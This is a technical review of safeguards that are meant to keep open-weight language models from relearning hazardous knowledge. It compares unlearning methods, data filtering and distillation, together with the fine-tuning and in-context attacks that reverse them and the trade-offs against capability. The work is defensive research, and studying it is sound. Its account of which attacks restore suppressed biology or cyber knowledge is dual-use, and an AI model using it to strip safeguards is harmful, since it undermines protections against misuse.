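|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
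| 400 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Model A's average score is 0.30. Model B averages 0.48, 0.30, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 over its five 100-step intervals, so its overall average is also 0.30.

The two models have the same TRI but present very different risks. Guessing would produce a safety of 0.75. Model A shows no hazardous knowledge at any point, though few people would want to use it. An attacker would choose Model B, because it answers 55% of the hazardous questions correctly after 100 steps and 70% after 200, and it is still an excellent model.

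Among the eleven real models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, TAR had the lowest TRI, at 0.145 (their text also gives 0.161). Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability was 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means that the model got only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, far fewer than it would by guessing, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. If every question in all four tests had four options, picking letters at random would give a TRI of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, which is higher than TAR's.

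The highest score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has no special defence against tampering. Llama 3 with LAT scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because halving the number of examples per training step changed the Llama 3.1 score by 0.022. RR scored 0.297, below the undefended Llama 3.1.

Dahlgren and Muhamed also plot safety and capability separately for each model. Those curves are more useful than the TRI for deciding whether to release a model, because they show whether it was ever both safe and worth using.

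### Whether the cost is worth paying

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall or fix the copies that other people have downloaded, even if someone finds a dangerous use for the model a year later. This is a reason to accept some loss of capability before release. But it also means that the developer can't repair a broken safeguard in those copies, as Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend tamper resistance only as a supplement to other measures.

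A safeguard that eventually fails can still be useful if it causes enough delay. Qi and colleagues compare such a safeguard to a safe with a burglary rating, which certifies that the safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. Developers could make similarly specific claims about how long a safeguard lasts and against which attacks.

Nobody will interrupt an attacker who has downloaded a model, the way a guard might interrupt someone who needs fifteen minutes to open a safe. The first person to remove the safeguard can also share the result with everyone else. Delaying attackers is more useful when they have little skill or computing power, provided that no one has already published an unprotected copy. The delay also gives others some time to prepare for what the model can do.

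A safeguard may also resist accidental removal by honest users. In TamperBench, fine-tuning on harmless data raised average harmfulness to 0.35 in the undefended Llama-3, but only to 0.26 in the version with CRL. CRL barely lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score.

Developers may also have legal reasons to accept a loss of capability. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and could be liable if a malicious user can easily adapt their model. Qi and colleagues add that governments may restrict or ban open-weight models if no safeguard for them works. In that case, a weaker model that people can download might be better for researchers than none.

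The main argument against accepting the loss of capability from tamper-resistant training is that users can go elsewhere. Given a choice between a TAR model that fails at school maths and an ordinary Llama-3, almost everyone would take the ordinary one, including anyone planning to misuse it. The developer would lose users without making dangerous knowledge any harder to obtain. If several developers release models of similar ability, all of them would have to accept that loss for the training to do much good, and each would gain users by refusing.

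The case for accepting a loss of capability is therefore strongest when a model contains dangerous knowledge that no unprotected open model contains. Even then, the benefit lasts only until someone releases an equally capable unprotected model. A large loss shortens that period, because a weaker model is easier to match. The loss may be worth accepting if the developer would otherwise keep the weights private, but it makes little sense for Llama-3-8B, since anyone can still download the original.

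## Whether preserving capability and resisting relearning must conflict

The fourth premise of the closeness argument is that a safeguard can last only if the model gives up some capability. TAR fits the premise, but one method that loses capability doesn't show that every lasting safeguard must. The premise is about the limit of what safeguards can achieve, where keeping more capability must mean resisting relearning less, and vice versa. A safeguard that falls short of that limit can still improve on both.

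Several methods from 2025 and 2026 preserve more capability than RMU and also resist relearning better, so RMU falls well short of the best available tradeoff between the two. These methods do better mostly because their changes to the model are more selective.

### Leaving shared representations alone

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France. Training can make "Paris" a less likely answer by weakening that fact, but it can also weaken the model's general representation of capitals, or its tendency to give an answer after the word "is". Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that ordinary unlearning causes a lot of this broader damage. In a small Llama model, unlearning the Paris fact also weakened the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, by 84% as much.

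They argue that this overlap in representations explains both the damage and the easy reversal. Weakening the shared representations lowers the model's general ability. If an attacker then trains the model on other facts that use the same representations, the training repairs them and the forgotten fact comes back.

CIR removes the shared part from each update before applying it. In a linear layer, the update for one token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. CIR subtracts the part of each vector that lies along the average vector, then the parts along the principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most across the forget set. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the inputs and 36 from the gradients.

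For example, if the input is (10, 1) for the Paris fact and (10, 0) for the Madrid fact, the 10 represents what they share. An update built from (10, 1) affects each fact in proportion to its input's dot product with that vector, which is 101 for Paris and 100 for Madrid. Removing the shared part from the update vector leaves (0, 1), and the dot products become 1 and 0. The update then doesn't affect Madrid, but it is also much weaker on Paris, so training has to take a larger step.

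Sondej and Yang also compared 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack on other facts. The attack did not reverse unlearning that happened before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, but it reversed most of the unlearning that happened later. In these runs, lost capability was a sign that the safeguard would fail, which is nearly the opposite of premise 4. However, Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1% threshold to fit these runs, and TAR withstood most short attacks despite losing far more capability than that.

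### Unlearning along minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tracked how representations changed along each principal component as a model unlearned and then relearned. Unlearning mostly changed representations along the few dominant components. Fine-tuning then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed less of the change along the minor components.

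Their theory treats the model as approximately linear and assumes that the attacker's data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set. After T steps of relearning, the share of a change that the attacker reverses along component k is then roughly

1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. If c·σ_k²·T is 3 for a dominant component, the attacker has reversed 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the attacker has reversed only 3%, and reaching 95% would take 100 times as many steps. The earlier single-direction example had the same structure: training quickly undid changes in directions that the data used heavily.

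Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average and the dominant components from the representation before calculating the forget loss, so training reduces the loss mainly by changing the minor components. CIR makes a similar correction later, when calculating the weight update, so a developer can use both.

Xiao and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker fine-tuned the model on 80% of the forgotten facts, and the researchers tested it on the other 20%. The table also includes MLP breaking, a forget loss from Sondej and Yang that applies the idea behind RR to the outputs of the MLP blocks.

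| | MMLU | WMDP-Cyber after unlearning | WMDP-Cyber after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

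Adding both methods to RMU raised MMLU from 52.8% to 64.7% and lowered accuracy after relearning from 54.6% to 43.3%. The model with RMU alone regained about 90% of the accuracy it had lost, compared with about 45% for the model with both methods added.

CIR accounts for the whole gain in MMLU. MCU alone lowered MMLU and barely improved resistance to relearning, but adding it to CIR reduced accuracy after relearning by another 7 points without lowering MMLU. The RMU baseline is also unusually damaged, as Li and colleagues lost only one MMLU point when they applied RMU to Zephyr-7B. The original model is a more informative comparison. MLP breaking with both additions scored within half a point of it on MMLU, and relearning restored only 18% of the lost accuracy.

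A control experiment supports the explanation. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the dominant components in MCU with the same number of random directions, accuracy after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone, so the benefit depends on which directions MCU removes.

The test is fairly narrow. Xiao and colleagues filtered the benchmark the same way as Sondej and Yang, whose version has 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions. A fifth of each set is only about 30 or 40 questions. The attacker also never trained on the tested facts.

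### Where attackers change the weights

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) directly measured the overlap between unlearning and attack. They ranked directions by how much representations of hazardous biology text varied along them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions also accounted for 36% of the variation in representations of harmless biology text. These directions corresponded to common English words and broad terms such as "virus", while lower-ranked directions corresponded to details such as a particular virus strain.

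A simulated attacker made 34% of its measured weight change in the top 50 directions, and four existing unlearning methods made between 33% and 41% of theirs there. RepSelect, a successor to CIR, damps the dominant directions and made only about 6% of its change in the top 50.

The comparison is stricter than most because unlearning stopped for every method once the model's outputs on Wikipedia text had changed by a fixed amount. Across five datasets and three models, RepSelect reduced the probability of the forgotten answers, measured after relearning, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival. MMLU scores stayed within 2% of the original model's. Sondej and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and trained only in the directions it had used. This attacker recovered less than one who fine-tuned normally.

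Longer training suppressed more before an attack but left less suppressed afterwards, so moving the model further did not make the safeguard last. Chen and colleagues reached a similar view with FRAG, which rewards changes to weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set.

RepSelect was much less effective against unwanted behaviour than against hazardous biology knowledge. Relearning raised the probability of hazardous biology answers in Llama only from 0.017 to 0.033. For answers that encourage animal abuse, the probability rose from 0.128 to 0.178, which is only about 13% below that of a model with no unlearning. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction per token compounds, leaving about 0.1% of the original probability for a 50-token answer. But that figure is for one exact answer, and an attacker would be satisfied with any of the many other ways to write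 it.

Sondej and Yang had expected this difficulty. CIR treats representations shared by many texts as irrelevant to the target. This assumption suits rare facts, but a tendency such as deceptiveness may depend on representations that appear in all kinds of text.

### A retain loss that allows the model to learn

A safeguard can also reduce a model's plasticity, its ability to learn new tasks, which MMLU doesn't measure. *Not All Change Is Damage* considers plasticity preserved if later updates still lower the loss on new tasks. In the experiments, researchers fine-tune the released model on a new task and test its accuracy.

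The method it introduces, Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. In each round, the program fine-tunes a copy on some of the forgotten answers for 20 steps and records the change in its weights, Δ. It then adds Δ to the defended model and trains that model to keep withholding the answers. If θ₀ is the model after ordinary unlearning and E is the change that the defence adds, training minimises

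L_forget(θ₀ + E + Δ) + λ·KL(q ‖ p)

where p is the prediction of the updated model, θ₀ + E + Δ, on the retain set, q is the prediction of a reference model, and λ is the retain coefficient.

The choice of reference matters a great deal. One option is θ₀, the model before the update. UMU instead uses θ₀ + Δ, a model without the defence that has received the same update. Call their predictions q₀ and q_Δ. The gradients of the two retain losses are related by

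∇L_old = ∇L_match + ∇ average[Σ (q_Δ − q₀)·log p]

The old reference adds a pull back toward the model's pre-update predictions on the retain set. The identity holds because the slope of the KL divergence with respect to a token's score is p − q, so switching from q_Δ to q₀ changes the slope by q_Δ − q₀.

Suppose the update raises the probability of "cell" in a harmless sentence from 50% to 70% before the defence has changed anything. With the matched reference, the slope is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, so the loss leaves the probability at 70%. With the old reference, the slope is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so training pushes the probability back towards 50%. The retain set contains none of the forgotten answers, so the old reference penalises ordinary learning.

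Whether this harms a new task depends on direction. For a small step of size ε on the retain loss, the new task's loss changes by approximately

−ε·‖g_task‖·cos(g_retain, g_task)

where the two g's are the gradients of the two losses. A negative cosine means that the step makes the new task harder. Over 100 defence updates, the cosine stayed negative with the old reference and approached zero with the matched one. Lowering λ makes each harmful step smaller but doesn't change its direction.

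### How UMU affected RMU models

The next table shows RMU models before and after UMU. FaithUn contains questions about real celebrities, whom models learn about in their main training run. The attacker fine-tuned either on a tenth of the forget set or on 1,000 harmless instructions. The last column gives accuracy on AG News, a benchmark for classifying news articles, after fine-tuning on that task.

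| | Recovery, forget-set attack | Recovery, harmless data | Retained knowledge | New-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-3B | 88 → 52 | 20 → 15 | 94 → 94 | 80 → 84 |
| TOFU, Qwen3-4B | 89 → 53 | 21 → 16 | 94 → 94 | 82 → 86 |
| FaithUn, Llama-3.2-3B | 53 → 16 | 14 → 5 | 78 → 88 | 78 → 83 |
| FaithUn, Qwen3-4B | 42 → 12 | 24 → 11 | 73 → 80 | 82 → 85 |

UMU improved both resistance and plasticity in all four cases. On TOFU, though, the attack still restored a lot, raising the Llama model's score well above the 14 it had before the attack. Some plasticity was also still missing, since the models scored below the 87 for Llama and 88 for Qwen reached by models that had never gone through unlearning.

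These numbers need confirmation. The FaithUn forget set has only about 33 questions. On TOFU, all twelve forgetting and recovery scores for NPO, NPO with SAM and NPO with UMU are exactly 0.68 points higher for Qwen than for Llama. Separate measurements of two different models would almost never differ by the same amount on every score. The RMU rows don't show this pattern, but it lowers confidence in all the experiments.

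The ablation separates the two parts of UMU, the matched reference and a selection step that releases whichever late checkpoint learns best in a short trial. These results are for gradient difference on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B:

| | Recovery, forget-set attack | New-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference alone | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| Old reference, no selection | 25.6 | 76.2 |
| Old reference, with selection | 23.9 | 78.9 |
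| Matched reference, no selection | 24.5 | 82.4 |
| Matched reference, with selection (UMU) | 25.0 | 85.2 |

All four defended models resisted the attack about equally well. Their ability to learn the new task differed by 9 points, about 6 of which came from the matched reference. In this experiment, most of the defence's loss of plasticity was therefore unnecessary for resistance. The selection trials used the same news task as the final test, which may inflate the result in the last row, but the matched reference also helped without selection.

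### A heavier retain loss and less recovery

If the closeness argument is right, a heavier retain loss should make a safeguard easier to reverse. UMU's developers varied the retain coefficient λ with the same model and data and the selection step still in place, and found that a higher λ made the safeguard harder to reverse.

| λ | Recovery, old reference | New-task accuracy, old reference | Recovery, matched reference | New-task accuracy, matched reference |
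|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.1 | 81.4 | 42.9 | 82.6 |
| 0.3 | 31.1 | 80.3 | 30.1 | 83.7 |
| 1 | 23.9 | 78.9 | 25.0 | 85.2 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 74.4 | 11.3 | 84.6 |

With the old reference, raising λ from 0.1 to 3 cut recovery from 44.1 to 9.7 but also lowered accuracy on the new task by 7 points. This looks like the conflict in premise 4, except that the resistance came from a stronger retain loss and the model lost plasticity, while its knowledge on the retain set improved from 89.5 to 93.9.

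An ordinary retain loss, like TAR's, applies only to the released model, but the loss in this experiment applies to the model after an update. With the old reference, this loss rewards a model whose predictions hardly change when someone trains it, so it isn't surprising that such a model relearns little and also has trouble learning anything new.

That explanation doesn't account for the matched reference, where recovery fell almost as far and new-task accuracy rose slightly. One might even expect a small λ to give the most resistance, since the forget loss then dominates. An untested possibility is that a strong retain loss makes the defence suppress the answers without disturbing anything else, and so steers it away from changing the shared representations that fine-tuning repairs.

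The sweep isn't a direct test of RR or RMU, whose retain losses don't involve an update. But it does show that preserving capability doesn't have to make a safeguard easy to reverse. The same kind of loss, with the same coefficient, can preserve or damage plasticity depending on its reference, and in both cases resistance rose with the weight on preservation.

### Regularisation that goes too far

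*Erase or Hide?* gives some evidence that the conflict can also be real. It distinguishes two ways to suppress an answer. Training can weaken the neurons that favour the answer, or it can leave them alone and strengthen others that oppose it. Its measure of a neuron's influence is

A = h·∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer. Common unlearning methods mostly added negative influence and left much of the positive influence in place. If the supporting neurons contribute +5 and new opposing ones −5, later training only has to weaken the opposing ones for the answer to return.

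SSIUU, the method it proposes, penalizes changes to negative influences, so training has to reduce the positive ones. On FaithUn with Llama-3.2-3B, recovery after a forget-set attack was 15% with SSIUU and 48% with gradient difference. Retained accuracy was 85% with SSIUU, 81% with gradient difference and 89% for the original model.

The researchers then varied the penalty's weight. At 0.0001, attacks easily restored the forgotten facts. At 0.001, the model was much more resistant and kept its accuracy on other facts. At 0.01, it was still resistant, but accuracy on facts outside the training data fell. At 1.0, accuracy on the retain set fell too.

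Over one range of the coefficient, resistance came without a visible loss of capability. Beyond that range, capability fell. A method that reaches the outer edge would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. The coefficient weights the penalty on influences, not a retain loss, and at 1.0 the training no longer converged properly. An extreme setting can reduce accuracy by disrupting training, even if a better method could have avoided the loss.

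### A lower bound on the cost of forgetting

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* argues mathematically that a trade-off is unavoidable. It compares knowledge from a model's main training run with facts added later by fine-tuning.

For facts added by fine-tuning, the minimum capability loss can be zero, because a developer can return to θ₀, the model before fine-tuning. The proposition measures this loss relative to θ₀, so losing anything else the fine-tuning taught doesn't count.

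For knowledge that θ₀ already has, let γ be how far the score on the target knowledge must fall. The proposition makes three assumptions about models near θ₀:

- The target score changes by at most K per unit of weight distance.
- The score on other knowledge is almost as high as it can be, so its slope at θ₀ is at most ε₀.
- Moving a distance d in any direction puts the score on other knowledge at least μd²/2 below what the slope alone would predict.

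It also requires that ε₀ be smaller than μγ/2K. Forgetting then takes a move of at least γ/K. Over that distance the quadratic penalty outweighs any gain from the slope, and the loss of other knowledge is at least

μγ²/2K² − ε₀γ/K

For example, with γ = 1, K = 2, μ = 0.4 and ε₀ = 0.05, the weights must move by at least 0.5, and the minimum loss is 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025.

The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that every change to the weights harms other knowledge. The paper itself calls this assumption strong, and making it is close to assuming the conclusion. The assumption also fails for rescalings that change the weights but leave every output the same. If the score for other knowledge is already at its peak, the assumption implies that such a rescaling would lower it, even though the outputs don't change.

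The conflict depends on whether the target knowledge can change along directions that other knowledge barely uses. Suppose the loss of other knowledge is ½(100·δ₁² + 0.01·δ₂²) for movements δ₁ and δ₂ in two directions, and the target score falls by δ₁ + 0.1·δ₂. Lowering the target score by 1 through the first direction alone takes a movement of 1 and causes a loss of 50. Through the second alone, it takes a movement of 10 and causes a loss of 0.5. A developer who uses only the first direction will see a severe conflict, but most of it comes from choosing a poor direction. If the second direction had no effect on the target, the loss of 50 would be unavoidable.

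The proposition also concerns forgetting, not relearning. Its criterion is a low score on the target knowledge, so a safeguard can meet it and still fail after ten steps of fine-tuning. Even if the bound held, it would give no reason to think that a lasting safeguard reduces capability more than a fragile one.

The experiments in the same paper fit the distinction between old and new knowledge better than they fit a fixed trade-off. In two models that handle images and text, unlearning removed facts added by fine-tuning within one pass through the data, while knowledge from the main training run faded much more slowly. The amount of capability lost in removing the older knowledge varied widely by method. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B on concepts the model should forget and on others it should keep.

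| | Forget, questions with images | Forget, text only | Keep, questions with images | Keep, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 86.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| RMU | 2.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 85.3% |
| Gradient difference | 13.9% | 31.1% | 56.7% | 68.1% |
| SCRUB | 3.1% | 41.2% | 84.1% | 87.0% |

RMU did little damage because it removed little of the model's text knowledge. Gradient difference removed much more and did a lot of damage. Deeper forgetting doesn't always do that much damage, since SCRUB cut text accuracy by about half with almost no loss on the other concepts. None of these models was tested with a relearning attack.

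### Where the conflict comes from

The evidence points to three sources of the conflict, and for RMU the largest is probably the choice of what to change in the model. CIR and MCU recovered nearly all of the MMLU accuracy that RMU had lost and made the unlearning harder to reverse. The conflict therefore isn't necessary, since it disappears when training avoids shared representations.

The retain loss contributes in two narrower ways. When a defence trains against simulated attacks, a retain loss tied to the model before the update suppresses useful learning, which lowered new-task accuracy by 5 to 6 points across the four settings in the UMU experiments. A retain loss can also work directly against the forget loss if both act on the same representations. In one of Sondej and Yang's RR runs, it abruptly undid the unlearning before any attack. Dropping the retain loss doesn't solve the problem,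 though, because when they trained CIR without one, under the same limit on damage, the model was less resistant to relearning.

The remaining conflict comes from overlap between what the model should forget and what it should keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applies the same unlearning methods to six models whose representations are entangled to different degrees, and reports more collateral damage in the more entangled models. For isolated facts, the overlap seems small, since the best methods lowered MMLU scores by less than one point. It is larger for tendencies, where even RepSelect left most of the behaviour recoverable.

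Hazardous biology as a whole probably falls somewhere in between. A model could forget the details of one virus strain and still teach an introductory virology course, but it is much harder to see how it could teach that course after losing the ability to reason about dangerous viruses in general, whatever retain loss the developer used.

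## Whether removing the knowledge itself would make recovery slow

Most people, whether or not they accept the closeness argument, assume that fine-tuning restores suppressed knowledge quickly because the knowledge is still in the weights. If so, a model that really lacks the knowledge should be slow to acquire it. The cleanest way to get such a model is to train it without the hazardous text.

### Models that never read the hazardous text

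O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology. They used another language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology, and their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of a smaller, more scientific set used at the end of training. Their weak filter treated the main data the same way, but a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final set and restored about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

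The list of terms is imprecise, with entries such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In one test it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the WMDP-Bio test, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version, the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

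| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

They then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers from WMDP's biology forget set, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than unfiltered models protected by RR, with or without added adversarial training. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikitext, which quickly undid RR, did not change the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores.

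This is a lot of resistance by the standards of the field, but the attacks still take little compute. Each took about 17 hours on two GPUs, roughly 0.2% of the 15,600 or so GPU-hours it took to train one of the models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think good data may become a bottleneck for attackers, since creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000.

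An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding RR to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

### What filtering costs

The filtered models are a good counterexample to the claim that resistance must reduce general capability. The strong filter lowered the average general benchmark score by half a point, and the weak filter raised it by almost two points. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

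The comparison is limited, though, because general benchmarks contain little advanced biology, so removing legitimate virology from the training data would barely change the scores. The models were also weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, and never trained any of the models to hold a conversation. A more capable model might infer more of the missing material from what the filter left in.

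Filtering also does nothing for a model that already exists. A developer who discovers a new hazard after training has to train again, which costs far more than the 1% for running the filter. A $476,000 computing contract covered O'Brien and colleagues' training runs, and their models were much smaller than commercial ones.

Filtering also seems to work less well for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of which had been trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with prompts containing examples of harmful answers. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies a model can pick up almost anywhere. RepSelect had the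 same difficulty with tendencies.

### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a way to get some of the benefits of filtering when a model has already learned the unwanted material. The method uses distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

The researchers first trained a small model on English and Korean, and a control model on English alone. To remove the bilingual model's knowledge of Korean, they trained it to copy the control's outputs on text in both languages until their outputs nearly matched. They also trained a new model from random weights to copy the control in the same way.

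All three models now behaved almost identically, but during 500 steps of fine-tuning on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the control. The new model relearned it at about the control's speed. The result was similar for models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

This is strong evidence for the shared assumption. The two students had the same teacher and ended up with nearly the same outputs, so the difference in speed must come from something left in the bilingual model's weights.

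A developer usually has no control model to copy, so the researchers next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. Students that started from random weights were again much harder to restore than the unlearned models, and in some cases came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Their resistance depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher had lost much of its ability to add and subtract, and its student resisted restoration less well.

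Training a student from scratch is expensive. The researchers' cheaper version, UNDO, is the noising method mentioned earlier. The student's starting weights are

θ_start = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

N is a set of random weights, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the unlearned model to destroy. With α = 0 the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. Distillation continues until the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the capabilities it should keep, or until it has trained on all the data once.

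UNDO's main drawback is the computation it requires. At α = 0.6, repairing the damage took about 35% of the original amount of training data for the language models and 20% for the arithmetic models. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

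If the developer doesn't have enough computing power, the model loses capability. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens. The researchers had neither that dataset nor the computing power to use it, so they distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% as many. The table shows how MMLU accuracy depended on the initial damage, which in these runs came only from shrinking the weights, without adding noise.

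| Damage (α) | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the model did no better than guessing. The researchers therefore used α = 0.25 in their WMDP tests, where UNDO slowed relearning but balanced resistance and capability only about as well as other methods. If Gemma needed the same 35% as the small language models, repairing it at α = 0.6 would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as the researchers used. Nobody has tested whether that proportion holds for larger models.

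### Recovery time and information

Rosati and colleagues challenge the assumption that removing knowledge guarantees slow recovery. They define recovery time as

τ = the smallest number of steps t after which the expected loss on the attacker's data is at most ε

Recovery time depends on the attack as well as the model. To state it, one has to specify which weights the attacker trains, which optimiser and learning rate the attacker uses, and how the attacker samples the data. A recovery time guaranteed against many attacks can be no longer than the recovery time under the fastest of them.

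They measure knowledge by mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, which is zero when the two are independent. The two quantities are the hazardous dataset and the trained weights for filtering, and the correct answer and the model's representation for unlearning. The question is whether a developer who finds zero mutual information could promise that recovery will take more than some number of steps.

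Rosati and colleagues prove that the answer is no. One reason is that rescaling can change how fast a model learns without changing what it computes. In the two-weight network y = w₂·w₁·x, write u for the product w₂·w₁ and g for the slope of the loss with respect to u. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes u by approximately

−η·g·(w₁² + w₂²)

The bracket is 13 with weights of 2 and 3, and about 400 with weights of 20 and 0.3, which give exactly the same outputs. The second network therefore moves about 31 times as far in its first step. Any guarantee based on information alone would have to be the same for both networks, so it would have to hold for the faster one.

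### No information, and recovery in one step

Their second argument uses a model that contains no information about the task but recovers in a single step. Let the input X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the correct answer Y equal X. The model's representation is aX, and the developer releases the model with a = 0. The representation is then always zero, so no decoder can learn anything about Y from it.

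The attacker minimises the squared error ½(aX − Y)². Because Y = X and X² = 1, this equals ½(a − 1)². At a = 0 its slope is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1 and the error to zero.

The same example applies to filtering. Suppose the model has a second weight for some useful task, and the developer trains only that weight, on safe data. The weights are then independent of the hazardous dataset, and the attack still takes one step.

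The example rules out a universal guarantee, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a real filtered model would learn virology. In the example, the input already contains the answer, so the attacker only has to teach the model to output it. Thousands of unrelated facts can't be recovered this way. If the weights contain no information about them, the attacker has to supply every one. Recovery time as defined here measures only how quickly the model fits data the attacker already has, so removing information can still protect against an attacker who doesn't have the data.

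Rosati and colleagues also tried a version of the example with a real language model, Pythia-160M, which they used to sort news articles into four categories. They set one layer of an added classifier to zero, so that its output was the same for every article, then trained only that layer. In the typical run, accuracy reached 70% after one step. However, they had already trained the layers on either side to classify news, so the surrounding weights still held much of what the model needed, even though the representation contained no information about the articles. The experiment is therefore compatible with the shared assumption.

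A model can also keep all the information and recover more slowly. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at zero. A harmful example pulls it halfway towards a label Y of +1 or −1, and each later safe example halves it. The weight ends at 0.5Y if the harmful example comes last, and at about 0.0005Y if ten safe examples follow it. In both cases, the weight's sign is enough to identify Y. But an attacker who closes 10% of the remaining gap between the weight and Y at each step needs 12 steps in the first case and 19 in the second to bring the squared error ½(weight − Y)² down to 0.01.

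An experiment with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, gives a more realistic comparison. Rosati and colleagues trained it to distinguish world news from business news, then unlearned this ability. Fine-tuning restored it in 252 steps on average. A copy of the same pretrained model that had never learned the task needed only 75, while a model with random weights hadn't learned it after 1,000. General language training evidently made the task easy to learn, and unlearning made it harder than it would have been for a model that had never encountered it. (The untrained copy was also much worse at the other news categories, so the two models weren't equally useful.)

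### Rescaling the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues then rescaled two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, one unfiltered and one with the strong filter. They multiplied the query weights in every attention layer by α and divided the key weights by α. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged and takes a single pass over those weights. They fine-tuned each model on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, with three different orders of the training data, and tested it on 100 other questions.

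| | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original scale | 68.9% ± 1.8 | 60.0% ± 2.2 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5% ± 7.6 | 42.7% ± 5.4 | 225 |
| Filtered, original scale | 58.5% ± 5.0 | 45.3% ± 4.1 | 150 |
| Filtered, α = 8 | 69.3% ± 4.4 | 54.0% ± 5.0 | 125 |

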